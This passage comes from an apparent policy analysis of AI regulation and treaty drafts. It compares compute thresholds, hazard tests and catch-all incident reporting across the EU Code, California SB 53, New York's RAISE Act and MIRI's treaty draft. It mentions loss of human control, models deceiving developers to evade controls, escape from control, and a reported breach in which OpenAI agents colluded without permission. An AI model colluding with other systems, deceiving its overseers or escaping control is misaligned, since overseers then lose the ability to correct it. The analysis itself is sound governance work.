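- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyber attack;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of the four, a company has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for weak testing and later improvements. It also has to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. This gives regulators some notice before a model passes a tier, although the company both defines the tiers and makes the estimate.

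CSET notes that developers are also expected to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the Code, a company lists possible risks, drawing on past incidents, near misses, information about similar models and warnings from the EU's AI Office. It then identifies which are systemic, meaning they come from advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm. The Code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power. Companies must also include open-ended testing in their evaluations, as it may reveal behaviour that no benchmark measures.

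The Hugging Face breach provides a rough test of this approach. The Code listed a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk a year before OpenAI's agents began working together without permission. But, like OpenAI's own list, the Code sets no threshold for collusion, so a company could judge collusion unlikely and never test thousands of agents together.

The Code's exemptions also combine general and hazard-specific measures. A company can skip parts of the assessment for one risk if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability or of that risk, and have no other known difference that makes it more dangerous. Model B, which matches A except in biology, could qualify for the biological risk if A had passed. But if A had passed because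 its developer monitored every user, and B's developer planned to publish the weights, B would not qualify.

The exemption from security duties is looser. Under the Code, a company need not protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that a thief could download the better one instead. The Code does not specify whether "inferior" means weaker overall or weaker at everything. A model that was worse than an open-weight model at programming but better at virology could be exempt under the first reading but not the second.

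### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of the post-training progress that perplexity misses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

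The law then defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

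SB 53 has a general trigger and a list of hazards, but no capability thresholds of its own. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how they test for them. The state can punish a company for failing to publish or follow its policy, but cannot easily object that the company's thresholds are too high.

The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The requirement works as a limited catch-all clause, because a report can reveal a danger that nobody had set a threshold for.

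New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Two large states have now adopted the same trigger and harm figures, which is useful for treaty drafters because a company operating in both does not need two classification systems.

Developers cannot contest California's trigger by showing that a model is weak, as they can under the European rule. This matters little while the duties are mostly to publish documents and report incidents. If the state banned models above 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would have a much stronger case for a right to challenge the classification.

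### Compute lines in the treaty proposals

Treaty drafters have mostly chosen lower figures than lawmakers have. The table includes the laws, proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, and the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above the line |
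|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation begins |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | International inspectors must approve the training |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train the model |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban, with exceptions |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Regulation begins |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume systemic risk |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Regulation begins |
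| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Publication and reporting duties |

The highest compute threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap reflects different duties, since a state needs less justification to require a report than to ban a model. But MIRI and Bilge both propose bans, and their thresholds differ by a factor of 25. A single number is easy to apply once the parties have chosen it, but compute itself gives them no basis for choosing it.

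MIRI's researchers say they would rather limit models by capability. They chose compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and the draft is meant to stop dangerous models from being built. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well, which requires more intrusive checks. The researchers also argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over wording. As a precedent, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

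Compute also ties the rule to chips, which inspectors can count. The draft would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At realistic efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, undeclared cluster could do modest training in secret but would need years to build a forbidden model.

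The draft counts either all operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers would still have every operation counted in full. This closes a loophole in the American computer controls, which depended on how officials counted operations on long and short numbers.

Falling compute requirements are a bigger problem. If they keep falling threefold a year, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using less than 10²² FLOP, without telling anyone. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, and developers training above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. A research ban is a drastic way to keep compute an accurate proxy, and many governments that might accept a compute limit would reject it.

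MIRI's draft relies on compute, but it also combines the two approaches. A version of the text is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt. Article II of that version defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition based on one specific harm. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can also order a pause below the 10²⁴ threshold if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour.

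An international agency could make exceptions based on purpose, approving larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that it considers safe. *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's governing council for this. In the longer version, the agency's director decides, but the United States and China can each veto the decision. The website version also allows training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, while the longer version requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

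A purpose-based exception would be awkward in a treaty concerned with biological weapons. If Model C took 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, it would need the inspectors' approval, but its developer could present it as medical technology, for which the agency may presume approval below the compute level where the ban starts. The exception is reasonable for MIRI's researchers, who are mainly trying to prevent superintelligence and want to keep useful narrow models. But copying it into a broader treaty would give a specialist model like Model C an easier route to approval than general models would have.

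MIRI's separate limit on further training would not protect Model B either. The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large improvements to the 50 to 100 large models that already existed in mid-2025. Restoring missing knowledge takes far less compute. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues used about 10¹⁹ FLOP (300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters) when they tried and failed to restore dangerous biology knowledge to a filtered model, as an outsider might. The same attempt on a model with a trillion parameters would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, still below the level at which MIRI's inspectors would have to approve it.

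### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the red lines

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses compute only as an "initial filter". Government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, revise it, and add other measures if compute proved inadequate. The institutes or other public bodies would then test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the country where it was being developed would have to pause development.

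Compute plays a smaller role in this proposal than in MIRI's draft, since crossing the compute threshold leads to a test and only a bad result leads to a pause. The institutes also have a great deal of discretion, because the proposal names broad types of risk but does not say how much ability in each is unacceptable. In a dispute between rival states, a developer would ask which capability threshold its model had crossed, and the institutes would need an answer that a foreign government could check.

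The review also describes a disagreement over the burden of proof. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability probably doesn't pose that danger, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to produce positive evidence of safety. Righetti's argument suggests using hazard tests mainly to release models from duties that apply by default, which works only if testers have tried hard to elicit the ability.

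Red-line statements, such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, instead start with forbidden abilities or behaviour and use no general measure. They list what governments should prevent but leave governments to work out which models to test. With thousands of models in circulation, a treaty that turned the red lines into law would probably need a filter like the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

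The wording of a red line also determines whether it covers accidents. MIRI's researchers cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. They point out that this does not stop anyone from making such a device by accident. A similar ban on AI "designed" to attack computer networks would miss a general model that learned to do so while being trained to program better. A red line for AI therefore has to be defined by what the model can do or does, whatever its developer intended.

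### A filter, hazard tests and a catch-all

A treaty could combine these elements in three steps. An easily applied general measure, most likely compute at first, would determine which models must be tested. Each listed hazard would have its own test and threshold, and a model would be subject to the duties attached to every threshold it crossed. A catch-all clause would cover the remaining dangers by requiring monitoring and incident reports for every model that must be tested, and by allowing a model or a hazard to be added quickly.

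This arrangement puts duties on far fewer models than a general scale alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, at a correlation of 0.9, a general line low enough to catch 95 of the 100 most hazardous models put duties on about 240. If crossing that line led only to a test, and the tests were accurate, 95 models would carry duties. Testing all 1,000 models would find the other five, but would take about four times as many tests.

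The two steps also compound each other's errors. If the hazard tests missed one dangerous model in ten, the number caught would fall from 95 to about 86. By contrast, the earlier rule based on the chip controls covers a model if it crosses any one line, so one measure can catch what another misses. But that rule requires somebody to run the hazard tests on every model.

The table shows how the three invented models would fare, assuming the filter is 10²⁵ FLOP, A and B each took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and C took 4 × 10²³.

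| Model | Above the filter? | Result of the hazard tests | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong at everything | Yes | Crosses the biology, cyber attack and AI research thresholds | All three sets, plus the catch-all |
| B: as strong as A, except in biology | Yes | Crosses the cyber attack and AI research thresholds | Two sets, plus the catch-all |
| C: small biology specialist | No | Nobody tests it | None |

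The treaty treats A as a plain listing would. B avoids the biological duties that a general scale would have imposed, provided that testers have tried to restore its missing knowledge. If A and B both turned out to be good at manipulating financial markets, their developers would already have to monitor use and report incidents, and the agency could add a new entry. C escapes the treaty's duties entirely, although the biological entry would have classified it correctly.

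The simplest remedy is a second, lower compute threshold for specialized models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and on models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is above the order's biological threshold but well below all the general thresholds in current laws. C would also be above the biological threshold.

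But someone has to foresee a danger to write a special filter for it, so this part of the treaty would work like a hazard-specific listing. It would also miss specialized models in other fields. The drug-discovery model that the OPCW's working group described worked with chemistry instead of biological sequences and almost certainly needed much less than 10²³ FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover much ordinary university research.

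Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting AI systems into three tiers that determine who may use them and on what conditions. A system goes in the highest tier indicated by any of four considerations: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. Compute can raise a system's tier but never lower it. A harmless stated purpose cannot lower it either. A system may be placed a tier higher until its developer demonstrates that it is safe.

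They would place a system that specialises in biological design in a higher tier than a general system of equal capability. This might not be enough for C, whose general ability is low. Moving it up one tier from the bottom would put it in the middle, where some systems can still have open weights. It would reach the top tier only if someone ran a biological test and gave the result more weight than its general scores. Toh and Jain want tests of dangerous abilities to count most in that decision, but a regulator would still have to know that C existed and choose to test it.

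A specialist filter that works perfectly for single models would still miss the danger of B using C as a tool, unless testers connected the two. They would have to repeat this testing whenever a better specialist tool appeared, even for general models that had already passed.

### Objections to combining them

The most obvious drawback of combining the two is that negotiators have to agree on two sets of rules. Under the earlier assumption of four decisions per entry and a 90% chance of settling each, a general filter and three hazard entries would require 16 decisions, with about a 19% chance of settling them all. Three hazard entries alone would have a 28% chance. The parties could begin with a filter and one hazard entry, which would have a 43% chance.

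These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty, because a filter that only triggers tests is easier to accept than one that triggers a ban. Setting the filter too low wastes some money on testing. EU legislators could agree on 10²⁵ FLOP partly because a company can contest the result and the Commission can change the figure. The hazard entries would still be hard to negotiate, particularly the one for biology.

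A filter also has the flaws of the proxy it uses. A training-compute figure excludes the computing power used to run the model, and Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree over whether it should. A larger token budget alone improved models' results on the simulated cyber attack, and a training-compute filter would not detect that kind of gain. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit would have the same gap if a treaty used it as the filter.

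Developers would also have a reason to stay just below the line, and the hazard tests could not expose this because nobody would run them on models below it. Heavier use of efficient training methods would look like ordinary progress. In the example of 1,000 models, five of the 760 below the line were hazardous, so inspectors who tested 50 of the 760 at random would have only a 29% chance of finding even one. They would do better to choose models with warning signs, such as training data with a lot of biology in it, a jump in ability that the declared compute does not explain, or an incident report. Developers below the line would then have to declare at least their compute and the general nature of their data, so the treaty would need to place a light reporting duty on many models that inspectors would not expect to test.
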